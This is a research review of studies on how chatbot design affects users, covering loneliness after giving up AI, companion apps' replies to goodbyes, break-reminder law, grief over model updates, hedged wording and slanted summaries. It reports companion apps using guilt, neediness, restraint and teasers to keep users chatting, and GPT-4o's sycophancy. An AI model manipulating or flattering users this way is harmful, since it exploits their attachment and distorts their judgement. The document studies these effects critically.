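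In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Mood and broader wellbeing didn't clearly change. Two weeks after the experiment, there was still a difference in loneliness of 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

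These participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. This supports the idea that chatbots can displace human contact, and suggests they could do so without being especially warm.

Giving up AI helped people about equally whether they had used it a little or a lot each day, which suggests that the amount of time spent using it doesn't cause the harm. People who had had an account for longer benefited more. However, participants knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or a fortnight, and may have expected to socialise more during a longer break.

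### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to change their minds. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in between 12% and 23% of conversations across three collections, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers audited six popular companion apps, collecting 200 replies from each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although only the apps' replies were real.

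| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app. Across all six apps, the share was 31%.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would be hurt, pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

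The audit doesn't establish that the companies planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend might produce a clingy goodbye without being told to prolong the chat. But the companies mostly earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they have little financial reason to prevent such replies. Flourish's results show that a companion app can avoid them.

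### How long people stayed, and how they felt about it

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each person then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, after which they could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies in a conversation with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the next table gives their ratings.

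| Type of reply | Example | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Teaser | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
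| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

(The ordinary goodbye in the second experiment was cooler: "Okay. That's all for now".)

Every tactic kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement seems to refer to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose at most about sixfold, an extra 82 seconds in this experiment.

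The teaser kept people talking by making them curious. With the other tactics, anger partly explained why people wrote more, as some stayed to object. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Politeness also mattered. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of users responded politely, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

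In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It apparently works without an established relationship, though both conversations were far shorter than the months some people spend with one companion.

People strongly resented restraint and neediness. They were more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more of them thought the company deserved to be sued. The teaser had none of these effects, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. It was also the most effective tactic, so a company that tracked both session length and complaints would have good reason to keep it.

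The teaser's timing is more of a problem than its tone. It is polite and would be harmless in the middle of a conversation. It would probably pass a test for pushy or emotional language.

None of these experiments measured lasting harm. An extra minute with Jessie doesn't matter much, but it might if it happened every night to someone who needed to sleep. The people who rated the apps were also reading a short exchange, and a user attached to a companion may find a plea touching, or much more upsetting than the raters did.

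### Delays, typing speed, questions and breaks

There is little controlled evidence on other pacing choices. The best comes from the experiment on waiting times mentioned earlier, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. In it, 240 participants used GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks and waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began.

| Wait | Thoughtfulness (1 to 7) |
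|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 |

People also rated the answers slightly more useful after a 9-second delay than after a 2-second one. The delay didn't clearly affect the other five ratings or how many prompts people sent. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

A delay might also give people time to think for themselves. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that well-framed pauses can help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. But in this experiment, only five people described using the wait productively, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone made better decisions.

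There is even less evidence on typing speed. The same experiment displayed text at 25 tokens per second in every group, so it can't separate the effect of slow typing from that of a slow start. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the classifier flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of text messages. Fang and colleagues suggest that voice mode may have cut people off before they had finished their thoughts. That would be a pacing problem that looks like disregard for the user, but they didn't test this explanation.

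The closest evidence on follow-up questions comes from the goodbye experiments, where one reply pressured people to answer. That reply was an accusation, so it is weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary closing question such as "Would you like a packing list too?" Researchers could give people the same answers with and without a closing question, then record how long they stayed and whether they were glad they had.

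The evidence on break reminders is also indirect. Zhao and colleagues found that a long break from AI reduced loneliness, but they blocked the assistants and recruited people willing to stop for $40 a week. A break reminder is a much weaker intervention because people can dismiss it in a second.

### California's three-hour reminder

Some lawmakers have acted without waiting for better evidence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots in the state to remind certain users that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The reminder must appear at least every three hours during a continuing interaction.

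The rule applies only to users the company knows are minors. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, most bots inside video games, and simple voice assistants on standalone speakers. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT seems to fit the definition, since people use it for much more than work, but the law doesn't name any products.

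Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law requires a reminder only after three hours, which is a long time for a chat. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and an app would never have to show a reminder to a teenager who chats for two hours every night. The law also doesn't define a continuing interaction, so it isn't clear whether a ten-minute break restarts the three-hour count.

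According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft went further by requiring notices for all users at the start of every conversation and every three hours, although these only had to say that the chatbot was artificial. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, which might have covered the teaser and the plea. The final law has no such requirement, so it doesn't address manipulative goodbyes.

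There seems to be no direct evidence that the reminders work. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to strengthen the law, one supporting group cites the OpenAI and MIT finding that heavy users were lonelier, but that finding is a correlation, and the trial didn't include reminders. The law won't produce much evidence either, because the annual reports it requires from July 2027 must cover crisis referrals and companies' procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, but not how many reminders they showed or whether anyone stopped chatting.

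A simple trial could answer the question by randomly assigning users to see a reminder after 30 minutes, after three hours or not at all, then measuring their app use, sleep and time with other people. California has gone beyond reminders. In September 2026 the governor signed bills to protect children online that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

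### When a familiar chatbot changes overnight

A company can also end a user's relationship with a chatbot by changing the chatbot. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that active Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn it more than any other technology.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a larger study of such changes, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

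| Update | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

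These figures count posts, and the share of users who were upset could be much lower. Suppose a forum has 100 posts a month, of which 13 are negative, and an update prompts 40 extra complaints. The negative share rises to 38% even if nobody else changes their mind, and a handful of people could have written all 40. Reddit users are also likely to be unusually keen, and the researchers classified language rather than diagnosing anyone. The timing still makes it fairly clear that the updates set off the distress.

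It is less clear how much of the distress came from the change in manner. Replika removed a kind of content, although many users took this as a romantic rejection. The switch to GPT-5 was closer to a change of tone, but OpenAI had replaced the whole model, and some people missed the old one's abilities. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports on a study of posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts showed signs of attachment, and about 13% described depending on the model for work.

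OpenAI later said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*. Some users still mourned GPT-4o because the newer models communicated differently. Semafor interviewed a 45-year-old woman who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion and was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. California's law wouldn't require a break reminder for her, because she is an adult.

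Cases like hers make it hard to correct an unhealthy style safely. GPT-4o's tendency to validate users was a good reason to replace it, but the people most attached to that validation were also likely to suffer most when it disappeared. Keeping the old model available would spare them that loss but continue to expose them to its sycophancy.

Advance notice of a change might help. Negative posts rose by 13 percentage points after OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had announced beforehand, and by 25 after Replika's unannounced change. But Replika's users had come for intimate relationships, which alone could explain the difference. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes designing endings for AI companions so that users leave with some closure and social skills they can use elsewhere. When the paper was written, no platform had deliberately designed such an ending, so nobody knows whether a gradual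 farewell would ease the loss or only prolong it.

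## Do people follow confident, hedged or friendly advice more?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, friendly, humorous and gloomy wording from chatbots often changed people's confidence, mood or opinion of the chatbot, but mostly had little effect on what they chose. Certainty and bluntness seem to matter more. People report fewer errors in an explanation that sounds certain, and they may reject good advice that sounds like an order.

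### Confident wording and missed errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people check an explanation less carefully when it sounds confident. The 800 US participants each saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one deliberate fault: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Half the verdicts matched the label in a published set of moral scenarios, and half contradicted it.

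The researchers then chose a tone at random for each explanation and changed only a few words. Hedged versions used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt". In an invented example, the neutral "The man is likely taking the bag without permission" would become "The man might be taking the bag without permission" when hedged and "The man is obviously taking the bag without permission" when confident. The versions were almost exactly the same length.

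Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People who read confident wording were less likely to report an error than those who read neutral wording, but they didn't agree with the verdict more or trust the system more. The difference between hedged and neutral wording could easily be due to chance.

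The percentages in the first column seem to include the sound explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. People reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. These four figures average about 48%, close to the results in the table, while the three faulty kinds alone average 58%. So part of the drop with confident wording could be due to fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so confident wording probably led people to miss some real faults. Missing steps were also the most common fault when the team examined explanations written by six models.

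People who missed a fault agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed one gave the system a trust score of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who didn't. This comparison doesn't show that noticing the fault caused the distrust, because people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for mistakes. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the published label and 27% did if it contradicted the label. (Some of that 27% had a point, since reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict has presumably gone wrong somewhere.)

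The experiment may underestimate how many errors people miss in everyday use. Asking whether an explanation contains an error prompts people to look for one, and chatbot users get no such prompt.

### Longer explanations and the calibration gap

The calibration gap is people's confidence in an answer minus the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and its users are on average 75% sure of each answer. The gap is 75 − 55 = 20 percentage points, so users trust the chatbot too much. If more tentative wording lowered their confidence to 45%, the gap would be −10 points, and they would trust it too little.

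People can have no gap between their confidence and the AI's accuracy and still be poor judges of its answers. If 55 of 100 answers were right, users who were 55% sure of every answer would have no gap, but they couldn't tell which answers were right.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap slightly differently, as the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the probability the model internally gives it. In the paper's illustration, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 46%, but a person who reads the model's explanation is 95% sure the answer is right, a gap of 49 points. The two definitions give similar results if the model's internal probabilities are accurate. Chatbot users don't normally see those probabilities and have to judge from the wording.

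In the experiments, 301 people read explanations from three older models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were trivia or academic multiple-choice problems, and the researchers expected that most participants wouldn't know enough to answer the academic ones alone. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right.

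The team then varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, the model had already chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the extra text couldn't have improved the answer.

This fits the results from Chatbot Arena, where length affected votes more than any other feature of style. Length is least useful as a guide for people who can't check the extra detail, and they are often the ones who need advice.

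### Tone and the final decision

In an experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read an assessment by experts who recommended that a fictional city approve a budget to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. They decided whether the city should approve it, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

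Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions also praised the user's questions and added emoji. Some versions explained the arguments with comparisons from the user's job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (0 to 100 scale) | Switched from approving to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, with personal references | 4.4 | 54% |
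| Warm | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, with personal references | 8.2 | 56% |

(The last column covers only people who had approved the budget at first.)

Warmth and personal references each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone, but an assistant that combined them was about as persuasive as the neutral version. The researchers suggest that praise or tailoring may have looked like an attempt to persuade, but they didn't test this. Participants noticed the warmth, but it didn't make them trust the assistant more. They also rated the neutral assistant fairly warm, so the difference in warmth was modest.

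None of this clearly changed the decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had approved the budget now rejected it. Across the groups, only about 9% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. The arguments apparently mattered much more than the tone. However, everyone talked to the assistant before making the second decision, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. A yes-or-no choice is also a coarse measure, since a shift of a few points in confidence may not change it.

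In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) tested tone in three settings, on the theory that people expect different things from an AI system that recommends films than from one that gives expert advice. Participants judged the same items three times, first with no AI explanation, then with one in a neutral tone, and finally with the same content in a randomly assigned tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. A control group got the neutral tone again.

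| Task | People | What tone affected |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how much they wanted to watch invented films | 292 | Nothing clear across the whole group |
| Give an opinion on topics such as school uniforms after reading arguments in favour | 338 | Agreement and confidence |
| Predict defendants' risk of reoffending with the help of an AI risk score | 215 | Confidence, but not the predictions |

On the debated topics, only humour clearly differed from neutral wording in its effect on agreement. In the third task, one humorous explanation described a 51-year-old defendant as "more into knitting than committing crimes". Tone affected how sure people were of their predictions, but not the predictions themselves. All these outcomes are ratings that participants didn't have to act on.

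*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) measured donations of virtual money to a fictional wildlife charity. Its 360 participants, in the EU and the UK, had all given to charity before. Each talked for three minutes to one of eight GPT-4o chatbots raising money for the charity, then decided how much of €10 to give. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, in every combination.

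Donations didn't differ clearly between the eight versions of the chatbot. People gave slightly more when the chatbot was pessimistic than when it was optimistic, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the chatbot's attitude explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. Yet people trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, considered them less competent and felt worse after talking to them.

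The pessimistic chatbots raised more money even though participants rated them 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 points lower for competence. Across all participants, each extra point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Based on these ratings alone, the pessimistic chatbots would have been expected to raise about €0.55 less per person. Perhaps people can feel sorry for the animals even if they dislike the fundraiser.

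The researchers told the pessimistic chatbots to focus on loss and death and never to mention hope, so people heard different things about the animals as well as a gloomier voice. The experiment is also a weak test of authority, because only 59% of people in a separate check correctly identified whether a chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive.

### When blunt advice backfires

Psychological reactance is the urge people feel to resist when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. It can lead them to reject advice they think is right.

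Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied it with 158 people in the United States. Participants imagined situations in which they were about to ignore a sensible goal. In one, they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat more healthily, but were planning a large fast-food meal. They told a chatbot their plan, and it corrected them in one of three styles:

- direct, as in "You should not buy a new larger television"
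- polite, with phrases such as "perhaps you might consider"
- a staged slip, in which the chatbot seemed to let out a criticism and then softened it, as in "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase"

Each person took part in two situations and described how the reply affected their plan. One researcher sorted these answers without knowing which style each person had seen.

| Style | Anger (1 to 7) | Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | Plan unaffected | Would change the plan |
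|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 52% | 11% |
| Staged slip | 2.39 | 2.83 | 40% | 22% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 27% | 33% |

Three times as many answers showed an intention to change after a polite reply as after a direct one. One participant wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct".

Many people found the polite chatbot bland, and some expected to forget what it had told them. The staged slips were more surprising and struck some people as funny, but others felt shamed by them. A dull style might matter more in an app that gives advice every day, but the experiment couldn't test this because it included only two short chats.

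The answers are only stated intentions about imagined plans. The statistical test also treated each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In the paper's examples, some polite replies gave a reason, such as that a meal would be healthier, while the direct ones only gave orders, so part of the polite replies' advantage may have come from their content rather than their tone.

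Even so, the large gap between polite and direct replies contrasts with the flood barrier experiment, where warmth didn't help. The kind of friendliness may explain the difference. Yazan and colleagues added praise and emoji, whereas the polite replies here made clear that the choice was the user's.

### Which users are most affected

There is little reliable evidence on who is most sensitive to tone. Okoso and colleagues conclude that tone influences older people more, but the results for age were statistically significant only in the film experiment. Formal wording tended to increase older participants' interest in a film, and romantic wording tended to reduce it. Age explained about 10% of the variation in each case. Tone also affected men and women differently for films and for predictions about defendants, but follow-up tests didn't clearly identify which tones were responsible.

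In the flood barrier experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant less but were more likely to follow its arguments. They may have judged the arguments separately from the assistant. They may also have been overconfident, since the questionnaire asked how familiar they were with terms such as "token" and "prompt" but didn't test what they knew. Either way, people who say they distrust AI aren't necessarily protected from its influence. The result doesn't show that these people were more sensitive to the assistant's tone, because it concerns their response to the assistant in general.

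### Why it's hard to tell whether people relied on AI too much

Like the disease problem in the first section, most of these tasks have no right answer, so we can't tell from them whether people were right to follow the advice. There is no correct budget for an invented flood barrier, donation to a fictional charity or level of interest in a film. Okoso and colleagues measured how far people's predictions about the defendants moved, but not whether those predictions became more accurate.

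Researchers use tasks about an unfamiliar city or charity so that people's earlier opinions can't affect the results. But when more than half of people abandon the experts' recommendation after talking to a chatbot, they may be relying on it too much or responding sensibly to good arguments. To tell which, researchers need to include cases where the chatbot's advice is right and cases where it is wrong, and measure how often people follow it in each.

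The experiment on blunt advice offers a clearer standard for judging whether people should have followed the chatbot, because participants were meant to share the goal its advice supported. By that standard, the direct style made people rely on the chatbot too little. But the chatbot's advice was always good, so the experiment can't show whether politeness would also make people more willing to follow bad advice.

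### The case for hedging, and what it costs

The best argument for hedging comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal probability for its answer. They used uncertain language when the probability was low and confident language when it was high. This narrowed the gap between people's confidence in the answers and the model's, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

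Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were less likely to agree with an AI search engine's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. This hedging is useful when an answer is wrong but harmful when it is right.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that people follow 90% of its plainly worded advice and 70% of its hedged advice. The harm from hedging then depends on whether the hedged advice is right or wrong.

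| Wording | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 72 | 18 |
| Everything hedged | 56 | 14 |
| Hedges on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones | 70 | 15 |

In a hypothetical example, hedging everything stops people following wrong advice in 4 cases but puts them off right advice in 16. Hedging selectively prevents 3 mistakes and puts people off right advice in only 2 cases. Which approach is better also depends on the stakes, since preventing 4 dangerous drug doses could easily matter more than missing 16 good restaurant tips. None of the experiments described here measured how often hedging puts people off right advice, so the real figure is unknown.

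Selective hedging works only if the model's internal probabilities predict its mistakes and its wording reflects those probabilities. In the explanations that Park and colleagues collected from six models, markers of certainty were more common than hedges. They also found that confident wording reduced the reporting of errors compared with neutral wording, while hedged wording had no clear advantage over neutral. Removing words like "definitely" and "obviously" might therefore be a simpler first step, achieving much of the benefit without adding "perhaps" to every answer.

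What the hedge applies to also matters. "Perhaps" can express doubt about a fact or leave a decision to the user. The polite chatbot used it the second way, and people were more willing to take its advice. A chatbot advising the man in the first section's example could state firmly that the tablet lowers his risk of a heart attack from 10 in 100 to 7, and be tentative only about whether he should take it. None of these experiments tested that combination.

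## Slanted summaries and advice shown by default

People who ask a chatbot for advice know they are getting its opinion, but they may not notice a slant when it summarises somebody else's. In experiments from 2025, slanted summaries and compulsory AI advice both changed people's choices. A slant can be an accident, the result of a decision about what to show people and where, or manipulation, which means covert influence in pursuit of a hidden aim.

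### How often summaries changed the sentiment

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego measured accidental slant in AI summaries. They had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative.

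rate of sentiment change = summaries whose label differs from the original's ÷ all summaries

UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives this rate as 26.5% of review summaries. The published figure is 26.42%, and it also covers the interviews. Some of the results for individual models are in the paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and others are in the team's replies to peer reviewers.

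| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% |

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current chatbots.

Labelling errors could account for some of the changes. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If its errors on a review and on the summary were unrelated, they would create an apparent change in about 15% of pairs, close to the rates for the three best models. The true figure is probably lower, because a summary resembles its review and GPT-4o-mini would often make the same mistake on both.

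A changed label doesn't always mean the summary is misleading. In the paper's example, a customer praises a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and says at the end that they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary included the praise, the complaints and the return, so it arguably conveyed the customer's verdict well.

One peer reviewer objected that some changes of emphasis are reasonable editing, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a review summary should keep the original writer's judgement, and that people couldn't write summaries on the scale that AI does. That is a fair defence of the measure, but the study doesn't show whether human summaries would be less slanted.

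The detailed results for four of the models don't show a general lean toward the positive, although the announcement describes the bias as positive. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative. For each of the four models, only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

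### What "32% more likely" means

The team tested how summaries of this last kind affect people by having 70 participants choose between two manufacturers of products such as kettles and video doorbells, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. Participants chose a product about 84% of the time after reading a summary that was wrongly positive, and about 52% after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for it.

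According to the paper's abstract, people were "32% more likely to purchase" after reading a summary. The 32 is a difference in percentage points (84 − 52). The relative increase is about 60%, based on the more exact shares of 83.7% and 52.3% in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

However, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, so an average summary would have a much smaller effect. If 4 in 100 summaries turn a review positive and each of these raises purchases by 32 points, the average increase across all 100 is about 1.3 points. Summaries that make good products sound worse would reduce the average further.

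The experiment also can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of omission. A summary may sound more positive because it leaves out a complaint, such as that a headlamp is uncomfortable, and then its readers get less information as well as a different tone. Omission explained part of the effect in the 1981 disease problem too.

### Eighteen possible remedies

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to reduce sentiment change, primacy bias (a summary drawing more on the beginning of a text than on the middle) and wrong answers about recent news. No remedy worked for every model and every fault. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B on reviews.

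| Remedy | Sentiment change | Primacy bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice during writing | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Summarise the beginning, middle and end separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Tell the model not to omit anything or alter the sentiment | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% |

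The best remedy for sentiment change prevented only 9 changes per 1,000 reviews, and every remedy in the table made primacy bias worse. Making negative words less likely also risks softening justified complaints.

### Hotel summaries and slanted sources

Some evidence suggests that TripAdvisor's AI summaries of hotel reviews have a positive slant. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the summaries for 905 US hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.94 in the summaries and 0.71 in the reviews. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where customers most need accurate information.

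Part of this gap may come from comparing one summary with an average of many reviews. Suppose 86 of a hotel's 100 reviews score 0.95 and the other 14 score −0.75. The average is 0.71, but a summary that sounds like the typical review would score 0.95, and could do so even if it briefly mentioned the complaints. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the slant came from the model or from TripAdvisor's instructions to it.

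Slant can also come from the sources an AI system reads. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) reports a test of 19 influence techniques used in product comparison articles. The techniques affected the product rankings of all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4. The article's writer may have intended such a slant even though the chatbot's developer did not.

### When someone chooses the framing

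In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), researchers showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. Others had one at the top or in the middle of the page, which the researchers had slanted to stress either benefits or harms.

Summaries that stressed harms and those that stressed benefits both moved people's attitudes towards their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. The summaries stressing harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those stressing benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing the summary at the top made its effect on attitudes slightly stronger.

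These effects are modest, but each came from a single summary on a page. The summaries stressed different points, so people may have been responding to new information as well as to how it was presented. The experiment doesn't show that they were wrong to change their minds.

### Advice on request, compulsory advice and reflective questions

A company also has to decide whether to offer advice before anyone asks. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies research on behaviour to public policy, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four randomly assigned groups:

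- no AI advice
- advice on request from a chatbot called Pip, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash
- advice that BIT calls "shown" by default, although people actually had to send Pip a message before they could answer
- reflective advice, with the same requirement, but with Pip instructed to ask questions instead of giving answers

BIT tested four well-known biases using scenarios with two versions each. One scenario tested the sunk cost effect, the tendency to let money already spent influence a decision. In it, a volunteer has booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and the local library then offers a free room with better facilities and easier parking. Half the participants read that the club had already paid the hotel a non-refundable £300, and the other half that it had paid a non-refundable £30 and would owe another £270.

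| | £300 already paid | £30 already paid |
|---|---|---|
| Further cost of the hotel | £0 | £270 |
| Further cost of the library | £0 | £0 |
| Chose the hotel, no AI | 52% | 23% |
| Chose the hotel, compulsory advice | 32% | 16% |

(The percentages are derived from BIT's regression results.)

The library is the better choice in both versions because it has the better room and costs no more. Without AI, people who had paid £300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel. With compulsory advice, the gap was 16 points, because Pip told people the library was better whatever they had spent.

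The 29-point gap probably overstates the sunk cost effect. In the £30 version, staying at the hotel costs another £270, which is a sensible reason to leave. Someone who slightly preferred the hotel could reasonably leave in that version and stay in the other.

The other three scenarios tested these biases:

- Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out. A taxi driver takes the route that makes drivers late 11% of the time instead of the one that makes them late 15% of the time. The passenger either catches or misses a flight, and participants choose a route for the next trip.
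- Anchoring is letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Participants saw either 100 or 50,000, described as a random number, then estimated how many babies are born in the US each day.
- The decoy effect occurs when an inferior option makes a similar one look better. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online bundle for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125.

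The next table shows how much the answers differed between the two versions of each scenario. A larger number means a stronger bias.

| Bias | No AI | On request | Compulsory | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome (points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
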